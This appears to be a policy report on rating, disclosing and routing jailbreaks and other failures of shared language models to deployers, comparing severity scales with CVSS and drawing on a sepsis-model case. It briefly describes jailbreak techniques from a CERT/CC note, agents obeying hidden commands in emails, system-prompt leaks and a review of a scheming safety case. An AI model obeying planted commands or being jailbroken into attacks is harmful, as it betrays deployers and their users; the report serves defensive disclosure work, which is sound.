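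The draft uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging component that many Java programs use, to illustrate that comparison. In two hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool can, and the draft rates both as serious. In a third, a jailbroken model finds the same vulnerability today. Every scanner now detects it, so the attacker's capability gain is zero and the draft rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

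Ratings can therefore go out of date. The capability gain from a jailbreak falls as other tools improve, and its discoverability may rise as the technique spreads or automated methods find it again. A rating is hard to interpret a few months later unless it includes a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

Measuring against other tools also means that ratings can fall when models improve together, even though attackers as a group have more help than before. If five companies release models that can find a certain kind of vulnerability, a jailbreak of any one of them adds less to what attackers could already do, so it gets a lower rating. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a run of low ratings would not show that the overall danger was low.

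Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it. That rating would suit Anthropic, which drafted the scale, because the first axis formalises the argument it had just made to the government. However, CNAS had independently proposed similar criteria before Anthropic published its outline, including one that gives low severity to jailbreaks that unlock capabilities already available elsewhere.

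### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like CJS, it rates jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four components: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These correspond closely to Anthropic's four axes.

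The main difference is how the components combine. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that each component receives a score from 0 to 3 and that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The ceiling prevents a well-known trick that gives attackers little from being rated high merely because anyone can use it, while the floor prevents a jailbreak that unlocks something very dangerous from being rated low merely because few people know how to perform it. Anthropic's draft simply adds the scores, which offers less protection against overrating because high scores on the other axes can lift a jailbreak with a small capability gain.

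The Forum also measures capability gain against a baseline that changes as other tools improve. It plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. Developers that publish ratings in the meantime should name the version of the framework they used, since the same jailbreak may score differently under a later version.

CNAS's proposal includes a factor that the industry scales leave out: depth, or whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. This is useful to deployers that run agents. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity, instead of leaving the rating to the developer. The government would then match its response to the severity, from fixing the one weakness to identity checks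 or a complete suspension.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many companies' models a technique defeats. Its score, from 0 to 10, is

10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*),

where *BV* is the share of vendors affected, *BM* the share of models, *RT* the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and *FD* the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique defeats three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces output with 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95. The first two terms help a deployer judge whether a change of supplier would solve its problem. But the formula has no term for what an attacker could do beyond existing tools, so a technique that extracts freely available information from every model could score very high.

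| Consideration | CJS | Forum's framework | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks | None |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality | Retargetability |
| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion | None |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion | None |
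| Single exchange or agent task | None | None | Depth | None |
| Number of vendors and models affected | None | None | None | Both |

### What a deployer stands to lose

Software security has a longer history of rating flaws that affect many organisations. The usual scale for software vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. The software's vendor or a public database usually publishes a base score, which rates the flaw's general severity, assuming a reasonable worst case. Each organisation that uses the software can then work out an environmental score, which accounts for how it has set up the software and how much it depends on the affected data or service.

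The two scores can differ widely. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the base score for a flaw that exposes data within a single system is

6.42 × *C* + *E*,

rounded up to one decimal place. *C* is the loss of confidentiality, which counts as 0.22 if it is limited and 0.56 if it is high. *E* reflects how easy the attack is. For a difficult attack over a network by somebody with an ordinary user account, *E* is about 1.62. If the flaw exposes a limited amount of data, the base score is 6.42 × 0.22 + 1.62, or 3.1 after rounding up, which counts as low.

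Suppose a clinic uses the software and the exposed data are patient records. The clinic rates the loss as high, and the formula multiplies *C* by 1.5 because confidentiality is especially important to the clinic. The attack is no easier than before, but the clinic has more to lose, so the environmental score is 6.42 × 0.56 × 1.5 + 1.62, or 7.1, which counts as high.

An organisation that looks only at base scores may respond to flaws in the wrong order. *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026) describes a week in which attackers exploited a flaw in the server software ESXi that scored 2.7 and one in an Ivanti product that scored 4.3. These examples show that attackers sometimes exploit low-scoring flaws, but one week is too short to show how often. Alum also writes for a company that sells security monitoring.

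A flaw with a high severity score may also require no action from some customers. In October 2026, a researcher disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux kernel that can let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take over the computer that hosts it. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that the kernel's security team scored it 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed that the attacker would need some privileges inside the virtual machine. Amazon told customers of three of its cloud services that they did not need to do anything. Organisations that ran affected hosts themselves had to install a new kernel and restart. Knowing who operated the host was more useful to both groups than knowing whether the score was 8.8 or 9.3.

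The jailbreak scales have no counterpart to the environmental score. None of the four components in CJS or the Forum's framework covers what the model can access in a given product or who can interact with it there.

For example, suppose a jailbreak gets a model to search a network for well-known weaknesses and exploit one. Free tools can do the same, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. That rating is about right in a tutoring app for programming students, where the user only gets text that is easy to find elsewhere. But a hospital may run the same model as an IT support agent that can log in to its servers and execute commands. If a temporary worker who is supposed to use only the chat window tries the jailbreak, the agent carries out the attack from inside the hospital's network. The worker could have downloaded a free tool but could not have run it on the hospital's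 servers without the access the agent supplied, and the scale does not count that access as a capability gain.

An assessor could raise the rating to cover such a case, but the higher rating would then also apply to the tutoring app, and one general score cannot be right for both products. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly holds that an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not on the jailbreak technique alone.

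The scope of a scale can also reflect the developer's priorities. Anthropic does not count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its own system prompts. A deployer whose system prompt contains confidential discount rules may take such a leak more seriously.

Deployers can still learn something from a general rating if the developer publishes the separate scores. Discoverability and ease of weaponization indicate how soon somebody might try the technique on their product, and breadth indicates how many of the product's functions could be at risk. The hospital would want all three scores, but under Anthropic's draft it might get none of them, because scoring stops once an assessor finds no capability gain. Developers could easily fix this by scoring the remaining axes too. The hospital could then combine those scores with its own estimate of harm,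 and any deadline for its response should depend on the result.

### Failures without an attacker

Of the five common kinds of failure, CJS and the Forum's framework cover only jailbreaks, and only those that involve cybersecurity. They do not cover an update that makes a model flatter its users, a server bug that garbles its answers, or an agent that cancels a meeting without being asked. These failures involve no attacker, so there is no capability gain to score. CVSS doesn't fit them well either, because half of its base formula measures how easy an attack is.

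The severity of a failure depends on how often it happens, whether anybody would notice, and whether the damage can be undone. The developer can measure frequency in general terms, but the other two depend mostly on the product. When Anthropic's servers inserted Thai and Chinese characters into English answers in 2025, a customer using a furniture shop's chatbot would have spotted the mistake and asked again. A company that saved the same answers directly to a database could have stored damaged records for a week before anyone looked at them.

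## Getting the analysis to every affected deployer

A hospital cannot assess how a jailbreak affects its support agent until it hears about the jailbreak. An outside researcher or another organization's customer often discovers the failure. The news then has to reach the developer, other developers whose models fail in the same way, the platforms that resell the models, and finally the deployers.

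In software security, the routine for the first part of this process is called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately reports a flaw to the company that can repair it, and the two agree on a date to make it public. If the company ignores the report, the finder can publish anyway, which gives the company a reason to act. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral coordinator may inform them all. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988.

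### Whether the developer accepts the report

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI problems. Among model developers, 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI.

Companies readily accept reports that resemble ordinary security flaws, such as one customer gaining access to another's data. Among the policies that mention each problem, 10 of 14 accept reports of prompt injection, 3 of 11 accept reports of jailbreaks, and 1 of 7 accepts reports of hallucinations, or invented facts. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other companies object that such problems have no demonstrable effect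 on security or can't be reproduced consistently.

These are sensible reasons to keep a report out of a security team's repair queue, but not to leave the failure unrecorded. If the developer can't repair it, deployers will have to live with it, so they need to know about it more than if a fix were coming.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reviewed what the leading developers offered in August 2026.

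| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty programme for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Selected participants, who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | A programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid; finders coordinate the publication date with Anthropic |
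| OpenAI | A bounty programme for the same kinds of weapons | Selected participants, who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No way to describe the method, no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | No route named | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case, told by someone with a grievance, so it is weaker evidence than the exclusions in the table, which come from the companies' own policies. Those exclusions are narrower than they may appear, because Longpre and colleagues note that Google's bounty programme accepts three of the four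 kinds of prompt attack it defines.

A developer may also reject a report because the finder's examples are unrepresentative. Such disputes are hard to settle because often only the developer has the data to show how common the failure is. Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to help resolve them. Under their framework, the developer publishes an extended model card, which describes the model's purpose and known limits. The finder submits sample inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced, and argues that they contradict the card. The developer checks the samples and accepts or rejects the report. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the developer would not show the finder. The developer keeps the samples from accepted reports and reruns them on later versions,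 because a failure that disappears from one version may return in the next.

The framework's weak point is the model card, because a developer that promises little in it has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues note that the card for Mistral's base model was too sparse for their process. They would therefore count any sufficiently common use of a model as within the card's scope, even if the developer never intended it, though they don't say how common it must be. This rule would help deployers, many of whom use general-purpose models for tasks that no card mentions. But the framework is mainly a way to get a developer to recognise a flaw, and deployers still have to be told about it.

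### From one developer to the others

When a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, the person who found it may not be free to warn those companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks cannot disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all findings and communications. It is unclear whether someone bound by either agreement may report the same jailbreak to a second company. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 explicitly allows such reports.

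Developers could warn each other instead. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems. Eight provide for some coordination with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member reaches the rest.

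In 2025, CERT/CC tried to coordinate a disclosure across most of the large developers at once. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' models. The first wrapped a forbidden request in layers of fiction and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The second asked a model how it should not answer and affected seven of the eight. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought an attack was more likely because both worked across the industry.

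CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which offered Grok at the time, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' warning and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of companies notified.

DeepSeek is the only company with a statement in the note. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first technique, although it names DeepSeek among the affected services in the same note. The other six companies have the status "Unknown". CERT/CC also writes that various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services, but it doesn't identify them. A deployer that used Claude in April 2025 could learn from the note that the jailbreaks had worked on Claude, but not which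 versions were affected or whether Anthropic had done anything about them.

### Through intermediaries to deployers

Once a developer has a finding worth sharing, it may not know whom to tell. A notice sent only to its direct customers would miss the deployers that buy through a cloud platform. The platform knows its own customers, but some of those are software suppliers with customers of their own. Suppose a hospital buys its support agent from a supplier that gets the model through a cloud platform. If the developer, the platform and the supplier each take a week to review a notice before passing it on, the hospital hears about the failure three weeks late. It may also get a less useful notice, because each company is likely to cut details that don't concern its own service.

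Longpre and Appel want a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to the affected data providers, developers, model hosts, app makers and government agencies, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, the Center would decide how long to delay public disclosure and handle requests to extend the delay. Longpre and Appel recognise that its list of recipients would be incomplete, because companies build models into products without saying so.

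FLARE-AI, the reporting tool described earlier, already does some of this routing and can include CERT/CC among the recipients. But it doesn't store reports, so someone else has to follow up with the recipients and set a publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would do both and also rate severity. It would notify affected developers and governments simultaneously, under a limited embargo. Deployers are not on its list of early recipients, so they would presumably find out when the public did. The Center would serve deployers better because its intended recipients include app makers.

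Software companies have similar trouble working out which products a flaw affects. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat told a CVE Program forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery in July that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flawed component to the products that contain it (CVE Program, 2026). Customers get false alarms, and staff have to sort them out by hand.

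### An identifier and a status

The CVE Program maintains the standard list of publicly known software vulnerabilities. Each entry has a number, so a developer, a cloud platform and a customer know they are discussing the same flaw. The number does not indicate how urgent the flaw is. Failures in shared models need similar numbers because two companies may describe one jailbreak differently, and a deployer that receives both descriptions may investigate it twice.

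Software suppliers can add a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which uses one of four statuses to tell customers whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The table shows how these statuses apply to a model that obeys hidden commands in emails.

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected | An email agent that can send messages without approval |
| Not affected | A drafting assistant with no tools that displays no links or images |
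| Fixed | An email agent whose maker has installed a corrected model and repeated the tests |
| Under investigation | A calendar assistant whose maker does not yet know whether strangers' text reaches the model |

A supplier that chooses "not affected" should give a reason, for example that the product lacks the faulty component or that an attacker cannot reach it. For a shared model, the developer could publish a status for each model version and access route, and each product maker could do the same for its own customers. In April 2026, the CVE Program began a pilot to make its records more useful in this way. A flaw in one component can affect the products built on it differently, depending on how they use and configure it (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2026).

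The statuses would need some adjustment for models. "Fixed" is clear when a supplier has replaced a faulty line of code, but less so when a new classifier has cut a failure rate from 3% to 0.02%. An AI advisory should therefore give the remaining failure rate and the test used to measure it. It also needs all four statuses. The machine-readable version of the 2025 jailbreak note supports only "known affected" and "known not affected". Its product list includes only one company, DeepSeek, and marks it as not affected by the first technique. If a company using Claude checked this file with a program, it would find no entry for Claude, while a company using DeepSeek would be falsely reassured.

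OpenAI and Anthropic can now issue CVE numbers themselves, but neither is known to use them for failures in model behaviour. OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers to security flaws in the software it distributes and publishes advisories about them. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and it generally assigns no number to a flaw on its own servers. Anthropic gained the same authority on 28 July 2026 for the software, services and open-source projects it develops or distributes (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). A separate CVE pilot for frontier AI companies covers flaws that their models find in other people's software. Deployers therefore still depend on the status pages, blog posts and postmortems that developers choose to publish.

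NVIDIA argues that many apparent model vulnerabilities are flaws in the surrounding application. For example, attackers can copy a model's behaviour when a service allows unlimited queries or returns overly detailed outputs, and the service's operator can fix either problem. This distinction is a good way to decide who should repair such a flaw, but it works less well for a jailbreak that succeeds against the same weights in thousands of ordinary applications. The makers of those applications need a common name for the failure, whether or not it counts as a software vulnerability.

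The name could come from the AI Vulnerability Database instead of the CVE Program. The database assigns its own numbers to AI flaws, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 vulnerabilities among the database's public entries for 2022 and 2023. The database focuses on problems that arise during development and does not cover deployment. Its numbers would help deployers only if developers used them in their own notices.

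### Knowing which model a product runs

An advisory about a model is of little use to a company that doesn't know it runs that model. Software suppliers increasingly provide a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. If the supplier of a hospital's support agent included the underlying model in this list, the hospital could automatically check the list against new advisories.

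The main formats can describe AI components but do not link them well to flaws. *TAIBOM* (2025) finds that SPDX can link a file or software package to a CVE entry but does not relate the flaw to the training process or the model's outputs. CycloneDX has more detailed vulnerability records, but they also cover only individual components. Model cards contain no CVE information. The paper proposes separate, signed records for a system's training code, running code, weights and configuration, so that anyone holding the records can detect an unauthorised change to any of these parts.

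This would work best for open-weight models. A deployer can compute a hash of its weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and compare it with the one in an advisory. A deployer of a hosted model doesn't have the file, so it can list only the name it buys the model under. A dated version name may be good enough. If the name always points to the newest version, as "chatgpt-4o-latest" did, the listing can become out of date overnight. The name also doesn't identify the safety classifiers and serving software, where several of the failures described earlier began.

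### How much to reveal, and when

Early warning lets deployers protect themselves before a fix exists. They can remove the model's access to a tool, require a person to approve its actions, or search their logs for signs of harm. But attackers read the same warnings, and a jailbreak is easier to copy than most software exploits because it is often just text.

The usual compromise is to release information in stages. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, makes edited prompts, scoring rules and summary results public. It restricts the full transcripts, and the identity of the provider whose model produced each one, to peer reviewers and affected providers. The researchers can also supply a cryptographic commitment, which lets a recipient check that everyone received the same unaltered data.

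Deployers get only the public set under this arrangement. Giving all of them the full transcripts would be risky. If 1,000 companies received a working jailbreak and each independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. At first, most deployers only need to know which versions are affected, what kind of input triggers the failure and what interim measure to take, and they can do without the working prompt. The developer could reserve the full tests for the few deployers with the most to lose, such as hospitals and companies whose agents can move money.

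Even a general description can help attackers. The CERT/CC note explains each technique in a few sentences, and a skilled attacker could probably reconstruct the prompts from them. But keeping a technique secret may not delay attackers much, because automated methods can now find jailbreaks. A warning should therefore go out early if deployers can act on it, though there is a better case for waiting if they can do nothing until the developer repairs the model.

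The wait before publication needs an end date. In software, publication normally follows the repair, but a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, so a rule that allows publication only after a fix could keep it secret indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders publish a general account after a repair or a set period, whichever comes first. The Google researchers who reported a "divergence attack" on ChatGPT followed the same principle in 2023, giving OpenAI 90 days before they published.

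People who find failures do not always wait to publish them, and a developer that learns of a publication late has less time to warn its customers. The people who handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether a finder has published or is about to. Of the 12 reporting forms in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question.

### Silent repairs and models without a customer list

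The operator of a hosted model can repair a failure without telling anyone, but deployers may still have work to do after the repair. If the email agent forwarded invoices to a stranger last week, its maker has to find out which customers lost data. A deployer that switched off a feature as an interim measure needs to know when it can safely switch it back on. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to server-side flaws, which makes sense if a number's only purpose is to get customers to install an update, but these deployers need the information for other reasons.

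Silent repairs happen in ordinary software too. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs, some of which the maintainers had released without an advisory. Users of open-source software can compare the old code with the new, but a hosted model's deployer can't inspect the change and may notice only that the product behaves differently.

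The developer of an open-weight model can announce a failure but has no list of users to notify. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models and found 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 code repositories. The models also spread through software packages, deployed applications and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), even though security advisories were available. Developers often used them without verifying hashes or checking where the files came from. These safeguards protect against unsafe or altered files, so the numbers may not carry over to failures in behaviour. But they do show that publishing an advisory is not enough to stop people using a model.

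Sites that host open-weight models are better placed to reach users. They could put a warning on the pages of a faulty model and its known descendants, and alert registered users who have downloaded the faulty model. Hugging Face, the largest such site, helped develop FLARE-AI. However, fine-tuning produces a new weights file with a new hash, so a search for exact copies would miss the descendants. Unless a descendant's maker has recorded its base model, the host may not know to add a warning.

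## How far the developer's findings hold in a deployer's system

An advisory may give a failure rate, and the deployer has to decide whether to believe it for its own product. Suppose a developer reports that its model obeys 20% of the hidden commands it meets in emails. The failure rate in a product is then

*t* × *f*,

where *t* is the share of emails that contain a hidden command and *f* is the 20%. If one email in 10,000 contains such a command, an email agent fails once in 50,000 emails. A recruitment agent that opens applications from strangers might meet a hidden command in one email out of 200, and it would fail once in 1,000. The developer's measurement could be perfect, and the two products would still differ fiftyfold. Nor does *t* stay put, because people who hear that an agent obeys hidden commands will send it more of them.

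The other factor, *f*, can change as well. The developer measured it on one combination of model, prompt, tools and filters, and developers do not always specify which. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer never intended. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The argument also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. If a developer leaves similar gaps when it reports a failure rate, a deployer cannot judge how closely its product resembles the tested system.

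### Prompts, retrieved text, tools and filters

A system prompt can greatly change how often a failure occurs. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins far more often with the "Nerdy" personality, though that is an extreme case because training had rewarded the habit with that personality. A deployer's prompt may also happen to encourage or suppress a failure, and the developer has probably never seen that prompt.

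Retrieval mostly affects *t*, because it determines whose text reaches the model. It may also affect *f*, since a command in the middle of 40 pages of contracts may work better or worse than the same command in a short email. The model's tools determine what a failure can lead to, and some failures occur only when the model has a tool to misuse.

A filter's overall catch rate may not apply to a particular failure. Suppose a model produces a forbidden answer in 2% of cases and a filter catches 90% of forbidden answers overall. The answer should get through in 0.2% of cases if the filter catches this failure as often as it catches others, but in 1.2% if it misses 60% of these particular answers.

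Neumann and Singh give a more general reason to distrust such multiplication. Components can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects, so testing each one separately may not reveal what they do together. For example, a filter might remove every suspicious web link in its own test, and a formatting step might pass its test because it only tidies up text. If the formatting step runs after the filter and turns plain text into live links, the finished product can leak data even though both parts passed. Agents are harder to test because they may choose their tools while they work, so the combination that runs may differ from the one the deployer tested.

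Neumann and Singh therefore want audits to examine the components and their interactions as well as the finished application. Their conceptual argument gives a deployer good reason to test its product as a whole, but they don't estimate how wrong a rate calculated from separate tests is likely to be.

### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's findings then describe a model similar to the deployer's but not identical to it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found in *Model Equality Testing* that the effects of fine-tuning are hard to confine to one task. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, using Wikipedia text for one version and programming exercises for another. They then had the original and fine-tuned versions continue passages from Wikipedia, and compared the outputs with a statistical test. A single pass through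 the training data changed the outputs enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time, even in the version fine-tuned only on programming exercises.

A company that fine-tunes a model to write code may therefore also change how the model handles emails. But the experiment shows only that the text changed, not whether any weakness became more or less common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that weaknesses survive further training. It compares two of Meta's models on multiple-choice questions, the text-only Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which also handles images. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The researchers consider this consistent with Meta having built the vision model on the text model. If so, on the questions both models got wrong, the text model's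 wrong answer almost always survived a substantial extension of the model.

Neither study tested whether a known jailbreak or a tendency to obey hidden commands survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might disturb a safeguard more easily than a mistaken belief about chemistry. A deployer with a fine-tuned model should assume that a failure in the base model is also present in its own version, though not necessarily at the same rate, until tests suggest otherwise. A finding that the base model is unaffected is weaker evidence about the fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning can introduce new failures.

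### The same model name on different servers

A deployer that doesn't modify the model may still receive a different version from the one the developer tested. Companies that serve models often compress the weights by storing them as less precise numbers, which saves memory and money. They may also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as the model's output, or slightly change how words are chosen.

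Gao and colleagues designed their test to detect such changes from answers alone. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a commercial endpoint (the address that receives a customer's requests) and to a reference copy of the model. The test then calculates

*D* = *S*(endpoint, endpoint) + *S*(reference, reference) − 2 × *S*(endpoint, reference),

where *S* is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, based on how many positions have the same character. If both sources serve the same model, an answer from one resembles an answer from the other about as much as it resembles another answer from the same source, and *D* is close to zero. In trials on models that the researchers had altered themselves, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten answers per prompt. These trials compared word fragments instead of characters, which makes differences easier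 to detect.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
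| Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale | 13 | 0 |

Some of the differences were large. By this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which comes from another developer altogether. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed techniques that alter a model's outputs. (Liang co-founded Together, one of the companies that passed. The paper discloses this and states that no company saw the results before publication.)

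An endpoint can give a different distribution of answers without giving worse ones. On programming tasks, *D* accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. The researchers did not measure jailbreaks or any other specific failure, so their results give reason to doubt the developer's rate at the eleven endpoints but do not show whether the true rate is higher or lower.

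A difference also does not prove that a company cheated, because honest companies do not all serve a model in the same way. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore compares an endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations, whereas Gao and colleagues accepted only two levels of numerical precision. On 26 honest endpoints serving the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, its test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. Some of the eleven endpoints in Gao and colleagues' study may therefore have been legitimate variants. If so, the companies running them did not cheat, but a legitimate variant can still have a different failure rate.

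Developers face the same difficulty when they serve their own models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them, though each needs its own optimisations. In August 2025, bugs affected Claude on only some of these chips.

The largest discrepancies come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical test correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of three resellers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official model. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice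 as high. The researchers caution that the identification test is probabilistic, and they do not extend their results to the other 14 resellers they found.

Researchers use anonymous resellers, although a hospital is unlikely to buy its model from one. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 services used in 187 academic papers. A paper may therefore attribute a failure to a model that did not produce it. Anyone who receives a report of a failure should ask how the finder accessed the model, as well as which model it was.

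### An older case from medicine

Hospitals learned some years ago that a developer's accuracy figures may not hold at their own sites. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula with no prompts or tools, so the variation in its accuracy between hospitals had to come from other sources, such as differences in their patients and records.

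The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

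Later validations found the same shortfall on average, with wide variation between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an overall result of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies' results. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

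Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a small sample was not the problem. One of the 2021 study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Epic and the researchers had therefore tested the same model against different definitions of sepsis. A deployer can have the same problem with a language model if the developer defines a harmful answer differently.

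Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed its use in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the results at the health systems were similar or better.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
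|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Even with a sound overall figure from the developer, each hospital had to find its own alert threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The thresholds may differ partly because each hospital had fine-tuned the model on data from its own past patients.

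The table also shows how much the reliability of alerts depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. After exclusions, about 18 of every 1,000 MetroHealth encounters involved sepsis. The model caught 60% of them, or 11, and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, or 39, so roughly one alert in five was right. With Oregon's 64 cases per 1,000 and the same two rates, about half of the alerts would have been right. Likewise, in a product where forbidden requests are rare, most of what a filter for them blocks may be harmless.

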